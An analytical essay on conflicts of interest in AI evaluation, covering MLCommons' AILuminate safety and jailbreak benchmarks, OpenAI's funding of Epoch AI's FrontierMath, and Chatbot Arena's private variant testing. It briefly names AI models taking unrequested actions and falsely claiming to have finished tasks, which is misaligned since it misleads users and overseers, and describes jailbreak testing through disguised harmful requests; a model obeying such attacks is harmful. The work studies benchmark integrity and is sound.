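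### Automated judges

People cannot read every answer, so a group of language models judges which answers break the standard. A model may favour answers that resemble its own, or misjudge one company's style of refusal, as OpenAI's grader did with Claude's. Ghosh and colleagues considered models built by Meta, Google and NVIDIA, among others, and combined several so that no developer's model would decide alone.

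To train and check the judges, two contractors had people label a sample of answers. Three raters labelled each answer, and the majority decided.

MLCommons does not reveal which models it chose as judges. It has a good reason, because a developer could install the same judges as a filter inside its chatbot and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. But outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a judge made from a Meta model is grading Meta's chatbot. MLCommons could reduce this doubt without naming the judges by publishing how often the judges' ratings differ from those of human raters for each company's models.

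The judges are deliberately strict because MLCommons would rather flag a harmless answer than miss a harmful one. Ghosh and colleagues say in their main text that the rate of false alarms is high, but their appendix, a questionnaire on about fifty ways the benchmark could fail, lists it as low. "Peter and Kurt" affirmed the questionnaire's answers. They are presumably Peter Mattson of Google and Kurt Bollacker of MLCommons, who both helped build the benchmark. An outside reviewer might have caught the contradiction.

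The questionnaire was still useful. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), it began as a list of flaws in an earlier version, 0.5, that could have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them.

### Grades set by comparison

A chatbot's grade depends on how often it gives harmful answers compared with a reference. MLCommons takes the two safest models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are fairly open for anyone to use. The worse score of the two becomes the reference. If the reference gives 600 harmful answers to 12,000 prompts, or 5%, the bands are:

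- Excellent: 12 or fewer, a fixed limit of 0.1%
- Very Good: up to 300
- Good: more than 300 and fewer than 900
- Fair: 900 to 1,799
- Poor: 1,800 or more

Companies benefit from a low bar, and small free models are an undemanding standard for the richest developers in the world. MLCommons calls "Good" the minimum acceptable level "given the present state of the art", so the industry's current performance defines what is acceptable. If every model became worse by the same proportion, most grades would stay the same. One safeguard is the limit for Excellent, the only one that doesn't depend on what the industry achieves, though no model was close to it at launch. The other is that the reference comes from the safest small models, so a company cannot lower the bar by releasing a bad one.

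Comparing a chatbot with a reference only partly corrects for false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it softens their effect, since the judges are equally strict with the reference, but false alarms also make models look more alike, which can help the worse products. Suppose the reference truly gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a chatbot 2%, which should earn the chatbot a Fair. If the judges also wrongly flag 4% of harmless answers, the measured rates are about 5% and 5.9%, and the chatbot gets a Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.4% would also get a Good, although it should get a Very Good.

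### The jailbreak benchmark

The main benchmark does not include expert attackers, so MLCommons built a second one to measure resistance to jailbreaks. Version 0.5, released in October 2025, covered 39 models, and MLCommons reported that none scored as well under attack as in the ordinary test. The results were unwelcome to the AI industry, which pays much of the consortium's budget, but MLCommons anonymized them, so no company had to answer for its own.

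Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the first full version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in October 2026, this time with names. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and left out specialised advice because an attacker would ignore a disclaimer. Each model received every request in plain form and in disguised forms based on known types of jailbreak. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the rates of harmful answers to the plain and disguised requests.

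Across eight models, harmful answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of the larger models (Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer harmful answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these three recognised the tricks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave answers that the judges misread.

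Violent crime had the largest increase in harmful answers of any hazard, from 1.56% to 16.67%. But the 1.56% represents only three harmful answers from 24 requests to each of eight models, so the starting point is very uncertain.

The judges are a bigger problem. In a sample of 859 answers that people had labelled, they missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. These rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because that many false alarms would have pushed the total well above the reported 18.65%. The judges must have made far fewer false alarms in the full run, perhaps because it contained more plain refusals. The published error rates are therefore little help in judging how accurate the headline figures are. The human labels are also weaker than before. Nine people rated the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict, but one person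 labelled the other 819.

Maple and colleagues chose the models by a fixed rule, based mainly on monthly downloads, which keeps members from picking favourites. They also decided not to grade any model that helped to build the attacks or served as a judge, but found after the run that they had graded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which had helped to write one attack. They kept the result, explained the mistake and calculated that it did not change the grade. This is the right way to handle an error, though an independent check of the calculation would be better still.

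Anyone can download the weights of all eight models, which let MLCommons control where its prompts went. Some companies also forbid this kind of attack in the terms of service for their closed models. As a result, neither release includes named results for how well the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google resist jailbreaks. A company that belongs to a safety consortium could reasonably be expected to waive such a term.

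MLCommons keeps the attacks secret from the public but lets authorised reviewers examine them. So far one member organisation, which Maple and colleagues do not name, has reviewed how the attacks work. If that organisation sells models, it has seen part of a secret test that its own products may face. One of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemma 4 did unusually well. Two Chinese models did too, so this isn't evidence of a leak. A published list of the organisations with access would let readers judge the risk.

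### Versions and standing with ISO

The ordinary safety benchmark has reached version 1.4. The current jailbreak test uses requests from the practice set, which developers may already have seen. MLCommons plans a version 1.1 of that test with requests from the hidden set, better judges and more human labels.

AILuminate has users outside the consortium. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses its results, and MLCommons says that two international standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. These citations don't mean that ISO has checked the grades or that anyone must use AILuminate to comply with the standards.

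MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on what makes a good benchmark, so it has a stake in rules that could be used to judge AILuminate. Few organisations have more relevant experience, and ISO's process limits the conflict of interest by including national standards bodies. MLCommons could still disclose which clauses it proposed.

The benchmark's independence is becoming more important because MLCommons wants companies to use its results when they buy and sell AI. In February 2026, it announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, which will offer testing as a service to developers and a simple risk label for buyers (MLCommons, 2026). Google and Microsoft would be backing a label that could help sell their own models.

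### Whether companies should help to write the test

Critics can point to the disclaimer rule, the undemanding reference models and the charities' lack of votes as signs that companies have made the test easier for themselves. All three suit the companies, though none proves that a company pushed for a particular rule.

The best reply is that a standard written without the companies would lack expertise and nobody would use it. The claim about expertise is only partly true, because outsiders can test for some of the gravest dangers themselves. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ranked the safeguards of four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But Maple and colleagues point out that this ranking leaves out hazards such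 as hate and self-harm, which come up far more often in ordinary chatbot use. Covering 12 hazards in several languages takes more people and money than most nonprofits have.

The claim about use is stronger, but MLCommons weakens it by citing the New Car Assessment Program, whose crash-test stars helped make safe cars normal. The American government runs that programme, and carmakers can comment on the rules but not vote on them. Buyers paid attention to the stars anyway, so carmakers did too. However, crash testers can buy a car without the maker's permission, whereas an AI company can forbid tests of its model or cut off access.

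The companies' engineers know how automated judges fail and how a developer might game a hidden set, so the benchmark would be worse without them. But they have no special knowledge of whether a chatbot that answers 5% of harmful requests should be called "Good", because that depends on how much risk the public should accept. MLCommons could keep the companies in the working group and let members who sell no models set the thresholds after a public comment period. Some companies might threaten to leave, but leaving would become harder as more of their customers asked for the grades.

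## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by a company it ranked

FrontierMath tests mathematics, not security, but it involves one of the best-documented funding conflicts in AI evaluation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, built the benchmark with OpenAI's money and gave OpenAI most of the questions and answers. OpenAI then announced a record score on it, and the public learned of its access about a month later.

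More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer. The marking is much less open to argument than that of AILuminate's automated judges. The dispute was about who owned the questions and who had seen them.

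### The launch, the record and the apology

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, and the first four versions of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. A fifth version of the paper, posted about seven hours earlier, thanked OpenAI for its support. Neither organisation mentioned that OpenAI had the questions.

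In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained on the web forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who paid and how much of the data OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have refused the work unless it could be open with its mathematicians.

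Days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms.

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 held-out problems that Epoch was still finalising.
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
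- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI could not veto scores, which is better than some terms embedded evaluators have accepted. But it controlled when the public learned that it had paid for the benchmark, and it allowed the disclosure only when it was about to announce a record score.

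Critics of the arrangement often treat three complaints as one, though the evidence for each is quite different: that OpenAI trained on the problems, that having them gave it an advantage even without training on them, and that the secrecy was wrong in itself.

### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

Besiroglu disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Several readers told Epoch to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not check compliance and developers often train on test data without noticing. A written promise would still have given Epoch something to enforce, and OpenAI more to lose if an employee reported a breach.

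OpenAI had not answered the question about training when Fortune (2025) reported on the dispute on 21 January. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Later models provide better evidence, because Epoch can compare their scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on the other problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 is a set of harder problems that Epoch added in 2025.

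| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Solved 52% of 237 | Solved 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | Solved 25% of 28 | Solved 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the left-hand figure should be higher in both rows. It is higher in the first row but much lower in the second, and Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out 20.

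These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. In Tiers 1–3, the true advantage on the problems with known solutions could be as high as about 25 percentage points, or there could be none. The samples are large enough to reveal wholesale memorisation, and they show no sign of it, but they concern models released well after o3. For the December 2024 version of o3, the only evidence that OpenAI did not train on the problems is McAleese's denial and the shortage of time, since the mathematicians had apparently begun writing them only around September. OpenAI probably did not train on them, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

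### How access could help without training

OpenAI could have benefited without training on any of the problems. For example, its researchers could try two training methods on small models. If one model solved 18 of 180 FrontierMath problems and the other solved 30, they would keep the second method. The next full-size model would probably do better on FrontierMath, partly because it was better at mathematics in general and partly because the researchers had used FrontierMath to choose its training method.

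Several commenters on the LessWrong post argued that a developer that can run the test whenever it likes gets guidance throughout its research, whereas a rival gets only one score for a finished model. Detailed solutions might also help a developer work out how to grade a model's reasoning step by step.

McAleese's statement rules out this use for o1 and o3, since choosing a method is a way of guiding development. It doesn't cover later models, and OpenAI had access to the problems for much longer while building those. Held-out problems can't show whether OpenAI used the benchmark this way either, because a training method chosen for its FrontierMath score should help about equally with held-out problems of the same kind. The two columns in the table would look alike even if OpenAI had gained a great deal.

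This complaint is therefore the hardest to test. It is also partly about fairness, because OpenAI's rivals could not use the problems in the same way. In June 2025, Epoch AI conceded in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models.

### Whether the secrecy was itself the fault

Epoch has admitted the non-disclosure, so there is little left to dispute about it. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. Anyone asked to take such precautions would reasonably assume that AI companies could not see the questions.

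The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch says it could still tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In its June account, Epoch said it had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for its name being withheld, but Epoch is mostly responsible for some contributors never learning that an AI company was involved.

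Even if OpenAI never misused a problem, contributors needed to know who was paying to decide whether to take part and on what terms. Some might have refused to help an AI developer build better models, or asked for more money than they would accept from a charity-funded nonprofit. Some may have hoped that the benchmark would warn the public about dangerous progress without helping a company speed it up.

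Readers of the o3 announcement also lacked this information. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". That is too harsh if he meant that the score was false, but a company announcing a record should mention that it owns the test. Some commenters did not mind the funding or the access but objected to the concealment. They seem to have the strongest case, because companies often pay for tests, and readers who know about the payment can allow for it.

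### From 25% to 10%

Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3 on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The model solved about 10% of the problems. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) contrasts this result with the higher score OpenAI had implied in December.

| | OpenAI's test, December 2024 | Epoch's test, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
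| Score | About 25% | About 10% |
| Model | A preview of o3 | The released o3, a different model |
| Computing budget | More than the released model offers | Lower |
| Problems | Possibly an early set of 180 | 290 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three innocent explanations for the difference: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or run it on the smaller set of problems. The smaller set probably can't explain the whole difference. A 25% score on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included those 180 problems and the model failed all 110 others, it would still have scored about 16%.

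*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview and had less computing power available. On those puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with a limited computing budget and 88% with the limits lifted, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. This looks like the same fall on a test that OpenAI did not own, although training may explain part of it, because OpenAI had included 75% of the puzzle dataset in the preview's training and had not directly trained the released model on it.

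*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a gap for the smaller o3-mini too, with OpenAI's figure at 32% and Epoch's at 11%. A repeated gap is consistent with a difference in method, but also with a habit of advertising the most expensive run. In December, OpenAI had also shown a lower figure for o3, of 10% or less, which is close to what Epoch found.

So the April result is weak evidence of cheating, but it does show that the 25% score came from a model and an amount of computing power that customers could not buy.

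### The held-out problems and later terms

Epoch's main fix was the held-out set, which works on the same principle as AILuminate's hidden prompts. At first, Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI would own these problems too and would see the questions, though not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer objected to this last term in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, and called the messaging muddled. His objection is good, because a company that has the questions can pay someone to solve them. If each problem took a specialist ten hours, 50 would take 500 hours, which OpenAI could easily afford. There is no evidence that it did this, but an independent test should not depend on the company choosing not to.

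Tier 4 has better terms because Epoch withholds from OpenAI both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original version. Epoch still has to send those questions to OpenAI's servers when it tests one of the company's models, the same exposure that MLCommons faces. But OpenAI would have to retrieve them from its records, which is more deliberate than opening a file it already owns.

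Epoch AI now states on its results pages, including *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2025, Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, tell every contributor who is paying, and name the funders before release.

Besides the risk of cheating, ownership matters because restricted access leaves fewer people to find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Other developers might have found some of these errors sooner if Epoch had been free to show them the problems.

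OpenAI paid Epoch for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, presumably this one. A company that pays for corrections could bias them in its favour, for example by reporting errors mainly in problems its models had failed. There is no sign of this in the results, since scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

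By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. The old benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models, and the terms of its successors matter more.

One successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that mathematicians have not solved, so there are no answers to leak. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to any buyer. OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes, so it can still use the benchmark to guide its research, but its rivals can now buy the same advantage.

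Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from public problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Anyone can see these problems, so private access to them is not an issue. But Epoch AI warns that published solutions may enter the training data of later models.

### Epoch's money in 2026

Most of Epoch's money comes from donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. With that much support, Epoch could probably survive losing any one AI company as a client. But Gyges objected to Coefficient Giving's links to Anthropic in METR's case, and those links are a bigger problem for Epoch because it takes the grants directly.

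Epoch also works for the companies whose models it ranks. Its work with OpenAI in 2026 included the Open Problems verifiers as well as the audit. Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate a mathematics system that year, xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic commissioned a small pilot in 2024. When considering a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data.

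Epoch's test of Grok 4 shows how this policy works when a client's model does badly. xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits for the test, and Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement. Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and reported that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. It also disclosed that it had followed xAI's advice on the limit for the model's output length. Readers therefore had far more information about this test than they had about o3's in December 2024.

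Epoch still doesn't disclose how much each corporate client paid, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of its income comes from OpenAI, the figure that mattered most in the invented case of Tern Labs. Staff moves are another possible source of conflict. By June 2025, Besiroglu and three other employees had left to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work with AI. AI developers are obvious customers for such data, so a cooling-off period would make sense for people who build benchmarks as well as for auditors.

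Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says gains from them would give it more money when its work matters most. This hedge is reasonable, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures, and its funding page does not name the companies. Epoch could keep most of the hedge by holding only chip makers and selling any shares in companies whose models it tests.

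## Chatbot Arena and Promptfoo, testing platforms with commercial ties to AI companies

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Developers cite its leaderboard when they launch a model. Since September 2025, the company that runs the site has also sold evaluations, and its customers include many of the developers it ranks. FrontierMath, by comparison, had one corporate sponsor. Two other testing businesses each have closer ties to a single developer. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing the security of AI applications. In 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests.

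Arena mostly measures user preferences, which reveal little about whether a model is safe. In October 2026 it added an alignment category to its leaderboard. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) reports that this category ranks models on how often they take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. A developer has more to lose from a bad score on those measures than from a few lost votes on writing style, so Arena's independence now matters for safety testing too.

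### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, chosen by the platform and labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Blind voting keeps brand loyalty from influencing the results, and new prompts arrive every day, so developers can't simply have their models memorise a fixed test.

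Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, where a model with strength π has a rating of 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant. A model that leads by 100 points wins about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 20 points wins about 53%.

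The method gives a model more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It can also rank two models that were never compared directly, if they have opponents in common. But it assumes that the published votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, and most of the controversy about Arena concerns that assumption.

### The 27 variants before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025, and worked out who had made the code-named models by asking the models about their identity.

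"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once, see the scores in private, and publish only the score they preferred. Shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and no academic laboratory had any.

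Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, so Cohere stood to gain if Arena's rules changed. The authors disclosed this, and also that they first became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to receive few votes. Much of their data is public, so others can check the most important parts.

The paper had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so it shows how many chances Meta had but not how much Meta gained from them. The clearer problem came at the launch in April 2025, when Meta advertised the rating of "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a model it had customised to appeal to voters. That model had ranked second. The version people could download was a different model, and it ranked about 32nd once the platform had tested it.

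The platform's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that its reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They also released more than 2,000 of the votes for public inspection. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of the leaderboard had relied on a different model's score, which is a more serious problem than relying on a slightly inflated score for the right model.

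### How picking the best variant inflates a score

A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose that a developer submits 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,300, and that each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. About two-thirds of the scores will then fall between 1,290 and 1,310. If the developer published a score at random, it would be right on average, but the highest score will almost always be above 1,300 by luck.

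The expected excess is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is 0 for one draw, about 1.16 for five and about 2.00 for 27.

| Variants tested | Chance that the best score is above the true rating | Expected excess | Excess after an equal number of fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 97% | 11.6 points | 5.8 points |
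| 27 | Almost 100% | 20.0 points | 10.0 points |

The last column applies if the platform combines votes cast after the release with the earlier ones. The new votes are unbiased because nobody used them to select the model, so they gradually reduce the excess.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic, because a model that wins half its comparisons reaches it after about 1,200 votes, ignoring ties, and Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a rating. The excess grows quickly with the first few variants and more slowly after that. Five variants give more than half the excess of 27, and three would give about 8.5 points.

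A 20-point gap reflects a small difference in quality that few users would notice, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two copies of a small Cohere model without telling the platform that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena, as Arena then called itself, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores lay within the normal margin of error. They did, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance.

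Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. This is fair if the developer then releases that exact model and Arena's voters want the same things as the developer's customers. A model that flatters people or writes longer answers than they need might win votes without being more useful.

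The two sides gave very different figures for the total effect. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that a simulation with 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that 20 variants raised it by about 50. Those figures can't both come from the same assumptions, because the first requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible for luck alone, but it leaves out whatever a developer gains by finding the variant that suits Arena's voters best.

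An easy remedy would be to print the number of variants beside each score. A reader who saw "best of 27" could allow for the role of luck in the top score, and the developer would not have to reveal anything else about the 26 models it didn't release.

### Voting data as training data

A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models have more votes therefore see more of what Arena's visitors ask.

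Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, received 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. One cause was that the platform showed some models more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from Reka appeared in at most 3.3%.

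LMArena said that the paper undercounted open models, whose share was 40.9% by LMArena's own statistics. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who built them, to make the site more pleasant to use. Visitors probably preferred this, but it still gave the most data to companies that were already ahead.

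To test how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
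|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's headline "112%" gain. The general knowledge score fell slightly, so the models seem to have got better at producing answers that Arena's visitors prefer without becoming more capable overall. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 also reappeared word for word in January 2025, so one month's prompts are a useful guide to the next month's test.

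LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, and that the experiment therefore proves nothing about the live leaderboard. The experiment is weaker evidence than the headline number suggests. ArenaHard's results usually track the human rankings closely, but that relationship could weaken once someone trains a model for the test. It is also unusual for a developer to start with no Arena data, because the platform publishes some of it. The experiment is still decent evidence that the data helps, and LMArena shares conversations with developers so that they can improve their models.

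The platform also decides when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues found 205 models that it had almost stopped showing, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement affected 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retiring models can distort the rankings because visitors' questions change. Suppose model B beats model D in 90% of mathematics questions but only 20% of coding questions. If the platform retires D just before visitors turn to coding, B's rating will include its wins over D in mathematics but not the losses it would probably have had in coding. In a similar simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of all four.

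### The reply and the new rules

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had capacity to test, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, since it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024.

On that last point, Singh and colleagues seem closer to the truth. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of its rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. A company could not use this option without knowing about it. Cohere says it learned of the practice only after asking the platform about its own results in November 2024.

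Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt one of them fully.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private scores to the developer, which may also withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the limits of the system |
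| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | No quota; Arena gives examples of reasons for retirement |
| Show a model more often when its rating is uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
| List every retired model | A public list |

In another improvement, if a developer tests a model under a code name and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. This rule covers more cases than the one LMArena promised in 2025, which applied only to developers that tested more than 10 variants. However, the 2025 promise set a minimum of 2,000 fresh votes, and the current text requires only "enough". Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 1,200 would reduce the 20-point excess in the earlier example to 7.5 points.

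Another new rule addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a leaderboard score before launch to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score and tests again. In April 2026, a line in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let developers choose the background instructions for a public model under test. The rules no longer include that line.

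Arena says it adjusts its calculation for how often it shows each model, so unequal exposure doesn't bias the ratings. That seems right, but the adjustment doesn't address the extra data that comes from showing a model more often, or scores that a developer saw and chose not to publish. Up to 80% of comparisons may now include an unreleased model, so volunteers could be spending much of their effort on private research for developers.

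### From university project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023 with corporate support. In their paper on the method, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), they thanked Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reports that they set up Arena Intelligence Inc. in April 2025, the month *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out. LMArena promised at the time that the leaderboard would never favour any developer.

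Investors put in $100 million the following month. In September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users. LMArena said it would rate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and offered flexible prices to nonprofits. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December rate.

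The way customers pay matters for independence. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that its income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. Arena's *$100M in eight months* describes the business as durable, but a developer angry about a ranking could stop buying almost at once, which gives it more power than a client with a three-year contract would have. Usage-based pricing also gives Arena a reason to allow many private tests. If developers pay to test unreleased variants, limiting them to three at a time would reduce Arena's income.

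Arena's investors give it a second set of ties to AI companies. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as leaders of the October 2026 round, which valued Arena at $3.1 billion. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Their interests partly conflict, since Khosla would like OpenAI to rank first and Lightspeed would prefer Anthropic. Both would lose if Arena's reputation collapsed, which offers some protection against bias. Customers would not lose in the same way, because they could find another way to test their models.

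TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with Arena's founders, raises the question of whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest, which it clearly is. The founders speak of "structural neutrality", meaning roughly that votes, rather than the company, decide the ranking. This is a strength, because an employee would find it hard to move one model up the list without altering votes. But employees decide how many private tests to accept, which models to retire, how to filter suspicious votes, and how to correct for style.

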